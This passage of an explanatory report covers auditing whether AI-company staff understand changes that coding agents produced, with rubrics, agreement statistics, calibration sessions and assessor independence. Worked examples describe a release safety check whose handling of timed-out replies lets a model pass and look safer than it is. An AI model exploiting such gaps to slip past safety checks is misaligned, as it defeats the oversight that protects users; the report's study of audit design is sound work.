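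Bodkin and colleagues want to grade what staff understood when they approved the work, so staff must tell the assessors if an answer rests on something they learned later. This relies on honesty, and a gate gives staff a reason not to say so. Assessors should therefore compare the answers with records from before the approval, such as notes on decisions, review comments and the engineer's conversations with the agent. A record of the engineer asking the agent in June why small batches pass would be good evidence of understanding at the time. A detailed commit message is much weaker evidence, because the agent may have written it. Missing records are ambiguous too, since people often understand things without writing them down. Bodkin and colleagues have assessors note any expected documents that are missing, but a team that answers well should not fail for poor paperwork alone.

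### During the meeting

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a limit of ninety minutes, which leaves time for perhaps a dozen questions with follow-ups. Assessors bring a list of topics but may depart from it. In the case about crashed runs, the mistake emerged only when the assessor asked to see the code that supposedly excluded them. "Show me where" is a useful follow-up to any important claim and is hard to rehearse for.

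Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. These uses can be hard to separate. Staff may ask an assistant to open the file with the safety check, but asking it where the program handles slow replies already gets them part of the answer, and a search tool may add a summary that gives the rest. An ordinary text search avoids this problem. In a remote meeting, staff could also read answers from a second screen. Assessors can make this harder by quickly changing details of a case, such as 60 replies instead of 40, but they cannot rule it out, so important audits should take place in person. Under the proposed rules, assessors may disregard answers they believe came from AI.

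The meeting should feel like a review of what went wrong in a system, without a search for someone to blame. Bodkin and colleagues rule out disciplinary action and any effect on performance reviews. That promise is hard to enforce, because managers receive the audit report and will remember who struggled. Leaving names out of the managers' copy would help a little, although in a team of three everyone will know anyway. Staff need to be able to report a breach to someone outside their own line of management.

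Some people understand their work well but explain it badly, particularly under pressure or in a second language. Bodkin and colleagues ask assessors to allow for anxiety, disability and language, to give people time, and to repeat each answer in their own words so the speaker can correct any misunderstanding. Predictions help because the answer can be a single word or number. Assessors can let staff write their predictions down before anyone speaks, which also stops the most confident person from answering for everybody.

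## Scoring the answers

After the meeting, the assessors turn the staff's answers into a grade. Bodkin and colleagues have published what appears to be the only rubric for this, and they call it immature because nobody has used it in a real audit. Two assessors could follow it and still disagree, so a company also needs to measure how often its assessors agree and how often they are right.

### The proposed rubric

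Assessors grade a team in five areas, and the rubric requires more thorough understanding in some than in others:

| Area | What the team should be able to explain | Depth required |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and design | The main components, how they work together, and the reasons for key decisions | Deep understanding |
| Software implementation | What the code does, how it fails, and how the result differs from what the team specified | Deep understanding |
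| Process | How and why the work changed along the way, and how the team handled unexpected results | Deep understanding |
| Key findings | The main results and how the team obtained them | Familiarity |
| Analysis of results | Evaluations, failures and anomalies | Familiarity |

The rubric has three levels of understanding. Deep understanding requires somebody on the team to be able to answer any question adequately. Familiarity requires somebody to show that they have considered the matter with reasonable care. Limited understanding applies to the inner workings of AI models, which staff need not explain any better than the rest of the industry can.

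The change as a whole then gets a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A team can pass with minor gaps. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if the gap is in a part that isn't critical or if the person who knew the answer has left. A single critical gap results in a failure, so good answers on design cannot make up for a serious mistake about the code. A pattern of weak answers about an important part also results in a failure.

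An organisation has to decide in advance how conditional passes count towards the failure rate. If 60 audits produce 6 failures and 9 conditional passes, the rate is 10% if conditional passes count as passes and 25% if they count as failures.

### Not understanding and judging badly

In the case about crashed runs, the lead could explain why the program combined three measures into one score. The team wanted to promote models automatically, and a separate pass mark for each measure had held up too many of them. The assessors therefore pass the team on architecture and design, but they fail it on implementation because the lead gave a wrong answer about crashed runs. The change fails as a whole because this code decides which models other teams receive. The program cannot promote more models until the team has checked whether a crashed run ever won, corrected the rule and shown that it understands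 the code.

The case about the rerun benchmark ends in a pass. An engineer is preparing a report on a model that the company may release, and the score on one reasoning benchmark swings by six points. The engineer suspects a fault in the data-loading order, competition for the shared computers, or ordinary variation between runs. Finding the cause would take about two days, and the report is due that week. The engineer reruns the benchmark on a reserved machine, gets a score in the usual range and reports only that score. In the meeting, the engineer says that the reported numbers do not depend on the cause, but cannot justify leaving out the first run when the assessor asks.

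Bodkin and colleagues treat this as an error of scientific judgement, which assessors should address in their recommendations but not count in the grade. They have good reasons. Research involves many debatable decisions, and an audit that failed teams for them would no longer measure understanding. It would also encourage staff to hide anomalies.

However, it is unclear whether this engineer understood the analysis. The argument that the cause doesn't matter applies only to the loading fault, which would have affected one part of the benchmark. If the cause was ordinary variation, both runs are equally valid, and averaging two scores six points apart would change the reported score by three points. The engineer was therefore wrong about what the reported number meant, much as the lead was wrong about crashed runs. Bodkin and colleagues write that the engineer understands the error when probed,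 but in the published exchange the engineer only admits to having no justification.

The assessor could settle this by asking, "How would you find out whether the first run was an outlier?" If the engineer says they would repeat the run several times and report the spread, they understood the problem and made a poor decision under time pressure. If they have no idea, they did not understand the analysis. The rubric already requires staff to be able to reason about a flaw once somebody points it out, so assessors should always ask a question like this before they attribute a mistake to poor judgement.

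### Where the wording is loose

The grade can also depend on which rubric category an assessor puts a question in. Bodkin and colleagues grade the answers about the rerun under key findings and analysis of results, where familiarity is enough. A stricter assessor could grade the same answers under process, which requires deep understanding, because the rubric lists the handling of unexpected results there.

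Scorers could also disagree about several of the rubric's terms. A team fails on implementation if it has "significant gaps" in explaining the code, and gets a conditional pass for a "meaningful number of minor gaps", but the rubric defines neither phrase. Read literally, the rubric also fails a team for a significant gap in explaining any edge case, however unimportant.

A company could count a wrong or missing answer as a significant gap if somebody who relied on it might release an unsafe model or report a false result. In the safety check from the previous section, an engineer who believed that a model with only 40 replies fails would have a significant gap, but one who forgot that the function keeps the remaining labels in a list called `scored` would not.

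### Point scales from programming education

Programming teachers have for years graded students' explanations of code. In an explain-in-plain-English task, a student reads a short function and describes what it is for. Many researchers grade the answers with the SOLO taxonomy (Structure of Observed Learning Outcome), which ranks answers by how well they connect the parts of a subject. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (Smith, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a function that adds up the positive numbers in a list. A student might say that it sets x to zero, goes through the list and adds each value above zero to x. This is a multistructural answer, which describes the parts correctly but not what they achieve together. "It adds up the positive numbers" is a relational answer, which ranks higher.

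This distinction is useful in an audit because an engineer with the code on screen can read it out line by line without knowing why any of it is there. But an assessor should ask what the code is for before marking down a line-by-line answer. According to *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (2025), some students may describe every line because they misunderstand the instruction.

A relational answer can also be wrong. The lead in the case about crashed runs described the program's purpose fluently but got an important detail wrong. *ReDefining Code Comprehension* describes a refinement of the taxonomy that has a separate category, relational error, for answers that show a grasp of the purpose but contain mistakes. These answers are the most dangerous kind in an audit because they make it sound as if the engineer understands the change.

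*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) used a five-point scale to score the answers of 247 students whom an AI system examined on their own programs. An answer scores 5 if it explains what the code does and why, 3 if it explains only what the code does, and 1 if it contradicts the code or explains nothing. One student, who had left a function empty and done the printing elsewhere, scored 3 for giving sensible practical reasons but not the technical one, that printing in that function is unsafe. Forgetting a variable's name does not lower an answer's score below 4.

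Auditors could combine these ideas in a short rubric. The sample answers below respond to the question "How does the safety check treat replies that take too long, and what could go wrong?"

| Score | Standard | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No answer, or one that contradicts the code on a point that matters | "It leaves them out, and if too few replies remain, the model fails." |
| 1 | Describes the steps correctly but not their purpose | "It makes a list without the errors, counts the refusals and divides." |
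| 2 | Explains the purpose | "It ignores slow replies so that a server fault doesn't block a good model." |
| 3 | Also explains how the code could cause harm | "Harmful answers are longer, so more of them time out, and the model looks safer than it is." |

The answer that scores 0 describes what a careful designer would have done, but the function does the opposite and passes the model. That answer still sounds more knowledgeable than the one that scores 1.

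A score of 2 on every important question could be enough for a routine change. For a high-consequence change, the team should also score 3 on questions about failure. If possible, assessors should decide which questions are important before the meeting. They should apply the definition of a significant gap to any questions that come up during the meeting.

The score should also reflect how much help the engineer needed. Challen and Zilles's AI examiner (*Scalable Conversational Assessment*, 2026) gives full credit only for points that a student raises without specific prompting. If the assessor asks "could the time limit remove more harmful answers than refusals?", the engineer only has to agree. An answer that follows such a hint should score at most 2. Assessors may also supply a missing point when they restate an answer in their own words, as Bodkin and colleagues recommend, but a transcript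 shows who raised it first.

### Agreement between assessors

In the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose, auditors would grade each area separately before discussing it, and should agree at least 90% of the time. This threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because auditors who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. If two auditors each pass 90% of changes and pick the failures independently, both pass a change with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They would therefore agree 82% of the time without any shared standard.

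Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. With 90% observed agreement, it is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. For 100 changes, the results would look like this:

| | Assessor B passes | Assessor B fails |
|---|---|---|
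| **Assessor A passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **Assessor A fails** | 5 | 5 |

At least one assessor failed 15 of the changes, but the assessors agreed on only 5 of those. If the audit were used as a gate, whether the other 10 passed would depend on who assessed them.

Kappa falls when failures are rare, even if the assessors are just as accurate. Suppose each assessor is right 95% of the time, whether or not the staff understand the change, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on about 90% of changes at any failure rate, but kappa is 0.81 if staff fail to understand half of the changes and 0.61 if they fail to understand a tenth. A pilot of 22 audits would also contain too few failures for a stable kappa. If both assessors fail the same 2 changes, kappa is 1, but if one of them passes 1 of those 2, it drops to 0.65. The pilot should report the full table of verdicts, not just a percentage.

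Graders can agree well when the task is narrow. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, two researchers sorted students' short explanations into relational, multistructural and incorrect, and reached kappas of 0.80 and 0.83 on the two questions they both graded. Agreement is harder to reach on broader judgements. Challen and Zilles cite research in which 28 people graded programming assignments with a shared rubric but showed almost no consistency. They also cite a British examination for doctors in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

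Challen and Zilles also checked their own agreement by separately grading ten conversations on a four-level scale. They gave six the same grade. They were two levels apart on one conversation, partly because one of them averaged the grades for its parts while the other went by the weakest part. Applying the same rule to both graders halved their disagreement. Auditors can avoid this kind of dispute by agreeing beforehand how to combine the grades for the five areas.

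If a meeting is recorded, more assessors can score it without attending. In *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, one psychiatrist interviewed each person who had claimed disability benefits, and three others watched the video. All four then independently rated the person's capacity for work. An AI company could do the same with recorded audits. However, everyone who watches a recording hears the same questions. A different interviewer might not have asked where the program excludes crashed runs, and would have passed the team. Comparing scores from a recording therefore shows whether assessors score the same answers alike, but not whether they would find the same gaps if they asked the questions themselves.

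### How medicine examines doctors on their own records

These audits resemble chart-stimulated recall, a method of assessing doctors. An assessor reads the record of a patient the doctor treated, then asks why the doctor ordered a test or ruled out a diagnosis. *Using Chart Review and Chart-Stimulated Recall for Resident Assessment* (2018) recommends such methods for trainees because clinical reasoning happens in the learner's head and may not be evident from the record alone. A merged pull request likewise shows little of what its approver was thinking.

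Quebec's medical licensing authority must by law assess practising doctors, whether or not they volunteer. For *Assessment of family physicians' performance using patient charts* (2007), Goulet, Jacques and colleagues randomly chose 25 family doctors from a pool of about 300, and then 25 to 40 of each doctor's patient records. They tested how well reviewers of the records agreed with each other and with the results of recall interviews. An assessor of AI-made changes would rarely see that many changes from one engineer.

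Medical researchers want to assess doctors on many cases because a doctor who handles one patient well may handle the next badly. In research on students who examined heart patients, most of the measurement error came from the choice of case, even among patients with the same problem. Studies of practising anaesthetists in simulated emergencies suggest that two raters would need more than 20 scenarios per doctor to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between doctors.

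The number of raters matters less when trained raters score something definite, such as a written patient note, but it can matter a great deal when they judge a live performance on a general impression. In one experiment with videotaped consultations, differences between raters were larger than differences between the people they rated. An audit meeting could resemble either case, depending on how precise the questions and rubric are.

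### One engineer's score and the organisation's rate

*Assessing the Reliability of Performance Assessment Scores* describes generalizability theory, a method for separating these sources of error. Suppose 20% of the variation in audit scores comes from differences between engineers, 50% from which change an engineer happens to get, and 30% from the assessor and everything else. If each engineer answers for n changes, and r assessors score each one, the reliability of an engineer's average score is

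reliability = 20 / (20 + 50/n + 30/(n × r))

With one change and one assessor, reliability is 0.20. Adding a second assessor raises it only to 0.24, while adding a second change raises it to 0.33. Reaching 0.7 takes ten changes, or about 450 hours of assessors' time per engineer at the rate Bodkin and colleagues expect. The percentages behind these reliability figures are invented, but unless engineers differ far more consistently than doctors do, one audit is weak evidence of how well an engineer understands the rest of their work. This is another reason to keep audit results out of performance reviews.

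Estimating the organisation's failure rate avoids this problem because assessors don't have to distinguish stronger engineers from weaker ones. A company could examine one change by each of 60 engineers, learn almost nothing about any individual, and still estimate its failure rate to within about 10 percentage points. The greater danger is an error that all assessors share, such as leniency, because a larger sample does not correct it.

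Comparing teams requires enough results from each team. *A new instrument to measure high value, cost-conscious care attitudes* reports that a survey of doctors needed answers from 15 to 52 trainees in each specialty, depending on the topic, to measure that specialty's average attitude with a reliability of at least 0.6. Understanding of code may behave differently, but a ranking of teams based on three audits each would mostly reflect luck.

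### Calibration sessions

Assessors who agree with each other can still be wrong. To find out how often they are right, a company can have them question people whose understanding of a change it already knows. Half of these people should know the change thoroughly, for instance from writing it by hand or spending several days rebuilding it. The other half should be capable engineers who have read only a summary and pretend to be responsible for the change. The assessors must not know which group each person belongs to.

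Suppose assessors hold 20 sessions with people who understand the change and 20 with people who do not. They fail 16 of the 20 who do not understand it, a sensitivity of 80%, and pass 18 of the 20 who do, a specificity of 90%. With so few sessions, the true sensitivity could be from about 58% to 92%, and the true specificity from about 70% to 97%. The company can later use these figures to correct the failure rate for assessors' mistakes.

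The sessions take less time than ordinary audits because the assessors can reuse their preparation. Four changes with ten sessions each would take about 300 hours, compared with 2,700 for the fictional developer's quarterly sample. But by the tenth session on the same change, assessors would know it better than they would in a real audit, so several pairs of assessors should share the sessions.

Raising the pass mark increases sensitivity but lowers specificity. If assessors required a score of 3 on every important question instead of 2, they might fail 19 of the people who do not understand the change instead of 16, but also 7 of those who do instead of 2. The higher mark might be justified for a gate on a dangerous system, but it would usually be worse for an indicator, because most staff probably understand their changes and false failures could soon outnumber real ones.

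Assessors can catch someone who has never seen the change more easily than an engineer who understands nearly all of it, so if the sessions include only experts and strangers, the measured sensitivity will be too high. Some participants should study everything except one important part, such as the rule about small batches in the safety check. Others should know the change well but explain it hesitantly, to test whether assessors mistake hesitation for a lack of understanding.

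Challen and Zilles tested their AI examiner in a similar way, by having a language model play students with different amounts of knowledge, as well as cheats and bluffers. They had to invent a scientific method as the topic, because a model pretending not to know a real one tended to reveal what it knew. After some revisions, the examiner gave all 11 simulated students the right grade. They later added a student who knew everything but mentioned each fact only when asked for it. This student should have received at most the second-highest grade, but the examiner gave the highest. Calibration sessions likewise reveal a mistake only if some participant's answers trigger it.

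### Scoring with AI

Bodkin and colleagues let auditors use AI to prepare but want them to limit its use in grading, so that every grade rests on the auditor's own understanding. Recent experiments support that caution, although AI graders can perform very well. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had AI models grade 570 students' answers to a programming exam that two people had also graded. The best AI set-up differed from the average of the two human grades by 1.64 points out of 35, while the two people differed from each other by 2.61. This comparison favours the AI because averaging cancels some of the human graders' errors, but three set-ups still did better than a human grader in a test that allowed for this.

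Small changes to the instructions could make a model's grades unusable. When Habibullah and colleagues told the models to grade harshly and never give partial credit for work that did not run, 14 of the 17 openly available models became unusable, and three of those gave almost everyone zero. The leading commercial models became stricter but still graded sensibly. On another exam, the same instruction improved the grading of seven of the 17 models because they had been too generous. An audit rule that one critical gap fails the whole change is a similar instruction to withhold credit. Training a model on about 3,900 graded answers largely removed the problem, but a company that does 60 audits a quarter would need years to collect that many graded audits.

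Agreement between AI models is weak evidence that their grades are right. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) reports that models grading programming assignments agreed closely with each other but little with the teachers. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) had three models grade oral exams separately, then revise their scores after reading each other's. At first, Gemini gave an average of 17 points out of 20 and Claude 13.4, according to The Decoder's *NYU professor fights AI cheating with AI powered oral exams*. After the exchange, 60% of the scores were within one point of each other. The models may have corrected real mistakes or just compromised. The same could happen when human auditors confer, so the pilot should record their grades first.

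An AI grader may also be more lenient during a conversation than afterwards. The examiner that Challen and Zilles built updated its grades after every message and gave 20 of 40 conversations the top grade. A different model that read the finished transcripts gave the top grade to 2 of them. The examiner's own model was also much stricter when it read the whole transcripts, so the main cause was grading during the conversation rather than the choice of model. Human assessors may also forget how much they helped, and could reread the transcript before settling on a grade.

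Sarne and colleagues tried to stop tidy code from influencing the grade for understanding. One AI model graded the code without seeing the exam, and another graded the exam without direct access to the code. The two grades were practically unrelated, but students with higher overall degree grades tended to do better on the exam. This suggests that the exam measured something other than code quality, but Sarne and colleagues have not compared the AI's exam grades with human examiners' grades.

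Smith and colleagues describe a way to check an explanation without relying on an AI model's opinion. A model writes a program from the student's explanation alone, and automatic tests check whether that program behaves like the original. If an engineer described the safety check but left out the rule about small batches, the new version of the check would probably fail a model that complied with all 40 requests it answered, whereas the original would pass it. The method suits short functions better than whole systems, and it cannot distinguish an explanation of what the code is for from a line-by-line description. The model may also fill in something the engineer forgot.

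At present, AI is most useful in audits as an extra reader. It can read every transcript and mark answers that contradict the code and points that the assessor raised before the staff did. If its grade differs from the assessors', somebody should review the recording. The company can check whether the AI adds anything by having it grade the recorded calibration sessions, where the right answers are known.

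## Choosing assessors and keeping them independent

The safety check in the earlier examples automatically passes any model with fewer than 50 usable replies. An engineer who says such a model fails is wrong, but the answer sounds sensible, and an assessor who hasn't studied the code will probably accept it. The people most likely to notice the mistake have worked on the system or with the people who built it, which also gives them the most reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues want assessors to be as well qualified as experts in the work they examine, and to get the same kind of introduction as a company's new engineers. Their pilot allows about two weeks for this.

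### Four kinds of assessor

| Assessor | Knowledge of the system | Access | Reasons to be lenient | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers from another team | Good from the start | Mostly in place | Colleagues may assess them next | Low |
| Internal audit staff | Grows over time | Broad, if the board insists | Managers want releases on time | Low |
| Outsiders working inside the company | Needs an introduction | Depends on a contract | The company may pay them and can end their access | Higher, especially if they also work for rivals |
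| Assessors whom a public body assigns | Needs an introduction | A law could require it | Some may hope to work for the company later | Higher |

Engineers from another team are the easiest assessors to start with. Working in pairs, 120 of them could do the fictional developer's 60 audits a quarter if each spent about three working days on it. But someone who assesses one change a quarter gets little practice, and the pairs would probably differ in strictness. Engineers who rely on the same coding agent in the same way may also think it normal that a colleague never read the code.

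Internal audit staff get more practice and can report to the board instead of to the managers who run the projects. Bodkin and colleagues warn that managers may still press auditors to keep quiet about a failure that would delay a release. Engineers could join the audit team for a year or two to keep its knowledge current, but they would often have to sit out audits because the work was their own.

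The company's managers don't decide whether outside assessors get promoted, but the assessors' employer may depend on the company's fees. Even a nonprofit that takes no fee may depend on the company for access to models and data it uses in its research.

A public body, rather than the company, could choose the assessor, which Bodkin and colleagues consider a strong protection against conflicts of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a related proposal, though for testing AI systems rather than the staff who build them. According to The Decoder, he wants mandatory tests by qualified third parties in four areas of risk, including automated AI research, and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. A public body would still have to recruit from the same small group of experts as everyone else.

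For now, the most practical choice is probably to pair an engineer from another team with an outsider. The engineer can quickly find the code that matters, and the outsider has less reason to excuse a weak answer. If they disagree about what the code does, they can run it, but the outsider should decide any disagreement about how serious a gap is.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that appointment and pay change auditors' findings comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there requires heavily polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit, and each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years:

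- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which was often less than the measurements cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
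- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. About 44% of these readings were over the legal limit, but the auditors had reported only about 16% as over it. Many of the false reports gave figures just below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention. The new system cut the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as legal from 29% to about 5%.

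Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain all of the improvement.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, which was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

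Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that it helped. But the researchers introduced it for all plants under the new system at once, so something else could have caused the jump.

### What carries over to audits of understanding

Gujarat's old audit system required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. Auditors still reported only about a third of the violations. An AI company that chooses and pays its own assessors therefore shouldn't expect accreditation and rotation to be enough to keep them honest. If its assessors were equally lenient, they would report a true failure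 rate of 20% as about 7%.

The size of the effect may be very different, however. Some auditors in Gujarat apparently didn't take all the readings they reported. Nobody has shown that evaluators of AI companies do anything similar. A lenient assessor would more likely ask easy questions or give vague answers the benefit of the doubt. This leniency is harder to prove, and the assessor may not be aware of it.

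Checking the result is also harder than remeasuring a chimney, because a team that faces the same questions twice will have learned from the first meeting. Paying assessors for accuracy is difficult too, because there is no instrument reading to compare their verdicts with. If a company paid them for agreeing with a second scorer, they might learn to guess what that scorer would say. Calibration sessions, where the company already knows who understands the change, would be a better basis for a bonus.

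Random assignment needs enough assessors to choose from. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat experiment each year, far more than the number of organisations that can currently evaluate a leading AI company from the inside. Auditors in Gujarat spent only about three days a year at each plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about a client. Assessors would clearly need that time to learn an AI company's code.

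Finally, the plants cleaned up because a regulator could fine them or cut off their electricity. At an AI company, more honest assessors would produce a more accurate failure rate, but staff might not change their habits if the rate had no consequences.

### Assigning, replacing and checking assessors

A company can still adopt much of the Gujarat system. An independent review board could keep a list of qualified assessors for each area, such as training code or release tests, and draw a pair at random for each change. A single list for the whole company would be simpler, but every assessor would have to learn every system.

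Random assignment also helps the board find out whether some assessors are stricter than others, since no pair consistently gets easier changes. The comparison needs many audits, though. If three pairs each do 20 audits and staff would fail on 20% of all changes, chance alone could easily give one pair 2 failures and another 6.

Before each draw, the board should remove anyone with a conflict of interest. Bodkin and colleagues exclude assessors who played a meaningful part in the work or supervised it. When assessors come from other teams, the rule should also cover anyone who reviewed the change, needs it for their own project or hopes to join the team that made it. For outside auditors, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a waiting period before people move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. It also recommends that auditors disclose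 all financial relationships, and that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

Rotation brings in assessors who haven't made friends on the team or grown used to its habits. But if a new assessor needs two weeks to learn the system, that takes up about 15% of a one-quarter term, compared with 4% of a one-year term. Replacing one member of each pair every six months would give each assessor a year in the role and always leave someone who knows the code.

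Both assessors should submit their grades before discussing them, as in the proposed pilot. This leaves a record of the original grades if an in-house engineer later persuades an outsider to change a failing grade.

A third person can then re-score some of the recorded meetings. At the Gujarat rate of 20%, that would be 12 of the fictional developer's 60 audits. If 10% of verdicts were too lenient, a random 12 would include at least one of them 72% of the time. The assessors should not know which recordings the board will pick. Since easy questions can make a poorly prepared team look good, the re-scorer should study the code first and write down any important question that the assessors failed to ask. If this took 15 hours per audit, it would add 180 hours, or about 7%, to the time spent on the quarter's audits.

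### How far assessors can rely on AI

Few assessors could study hundreds of commits without help from AI. Bodkin and colleagues let assessors use it to prepare and to support their analysis during the meeting, as long as they understand enough to lead the discussion themselves.

An assessor who relies on AI explanations could repeat the problem the audit is supposed to detect. Suppose an AI summarizes the program that ranks training runs and wrongly states that the program leaves out runs that crashed. If both the team lead and the assessor have relied on this summary, they will agree and the team will pass. Even if an assistant gives the assessor the right answer to each question 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, all 12 answers in a typical meeting will be right only 54% of the time.

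Running the code settles prediction questions, however certain the AI seems. For explanation questions, assessors should read the relevant lines and the team's original records instead of relying on a summary. A model from a different developer might not make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the change, but a company may refuse to share secret code with a competitor's system.

As a final check, the two assessors can question each other without AI before they meet the team. If neither can explain how the program handles crashed runs, they aren't ready to grade the team's explanation. The review board should also look for signs that assessors rely too heavily on AI, such as asking questions they cannot follow up.

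### The review board and appeals

Bodkin and colleagues propose that a regulator act as the review board if the law requires audits. Without such a law, the body that accredits outside auditors or an oversight team within the company could do it. An internal board is the weakest option, and it should at least include outsiders and exclude anyone responsible for meeting a release date. The board hears appeals and checks whether assessors are doing enough audits, neglecting parts of the company or becoming stricter or more lenient over time.

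The staff who attended a meeting receive a draft of the report and have a fixed period to request corrections. The assessors respond and issue the final version. This step is necessary because assessors can misread code or misunderstand an answer, but it also lets managers negotiate the findings. The assessors should therefore keep the draft and record the reason for every change.

If staff or their managers still disagree, they can appeal to the board, which studies the notes and any recording and usually meets both sides. The board can order a new audit by different assessors, but Bodkin and colleagues prefer it to rely on the original meeting, because the team would have had time to prepare for another one. Any restrictions from the audit stay in place during the appeal, so a team can't appeal just to get a release out. But this means a slow board holds up the team's work, so the board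 needs a deadline too.

Appeals can also distort the failure rate, because nobody appeals against a pass. Suppose 12 of 60 changes fail and the board overturns 3 of those verdicts. The rate falls from 20% to 15%, although assessors may have wrongly passed just as many changes. A company should report the rate before and after appeals. Re-scoring a random selection of passes would show whether assessors also passed changes that should have failed.

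### Who could do the work now

Few outsiders have both the expertise and the access an assessor needs. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, that until recently spent most of their time testing models. There are only a few leading developers, so each group has few possible clients and can't easily afford to lose one.

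The supply of independent assessors is growing. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm as a partner and said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive this access.

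On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised.

Developers still choose their evaluators, and some evaluators are more independent than others. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, though they would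 still depend on Anthropic for access.

Confidentiality rules could cause particular problems for audits of understanding. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion would have the developer's employees watch evaluators as they work. An observer could warn a team that assessors were studying its code, which would defeat the purpose of short notice. Another measure would stop evaluators from working inside rival developers at the same time, which would reduce an already small pool.

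Publication is also in dispute. According to Reuters, both developers sought strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic has since said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it removes confidential information but does not seek approval rights over the whole text. Assessors of understanding could avoid much of this conflict by agreeing in advance to publish only the number of audits, the failure rate and the method. Reporting that staff failed on 12 of 60 changes may embarrass a company, but it reveals no trade secret.

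Staff also need to feel safe talking to outside assessors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is correct, some employees may now be more guarded in an audit, so companies should tell staff in writing what they may discuss with assessors.

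### Whether existing standards and laws cover understanding

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The first matches the best current practice, and auditors at this level rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors get more access to non-public information and look more broadly at how the company works. Bodkin and colleagues consider this level sufficient for their audits. At the two highest levels, auditors would rely progressively less on trust until they could rule out serious deception, but this is not yet feasible. Staff interviews under this scheme cover only the company's procedures.

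AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency when outsiders evaluate AI systems. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it does not require access to the code behind those systems or to the people who built them, both of which an audit of understanding needs.

Bodkin and colleagues cite Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the state passed in 2026, as an example of rules that prompt developers to adopt more formal procedures. The Decoder describes California's SB 53 as a transparency measure. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for leading AI developers that requires staff to demonstrate their understanding before work can continue.

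A developer that wants to try these audits would therefore have to add them to an evaluator's contract. Besides giving assessors access to the code and permission to speak to employees, the contract would need to let them see the full list of changes, sample from it themselves, call in the responsible staff at short notice and record the meetings.

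## Calculating the failure rate and deciding what follows

At the end of the quarter, the fictional developer has a result for each of the 60 changes it sampled. It decided in advance to count conditional passes as passes.

| Group | Changes in the quarter | Drawn | Failed | Session missed | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-consequence | 400 | 30 | 9 | 0 | 21 |
| Routine | 3,600 | 30 | 3 | 3 | 24 |

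### Weighting the two groups

Staff failed on 12 of the 60 changes, or 20%. That is not the company's failure rate, because high-consequence changes make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the quarter's work. The 9 high-consequence failures represent 120 changes on the list (about 13 each) and the 3 routine failures represent 360 (120 each), which together make 480 of 4,000, or 12%. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the changes gives the same answer:

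0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%

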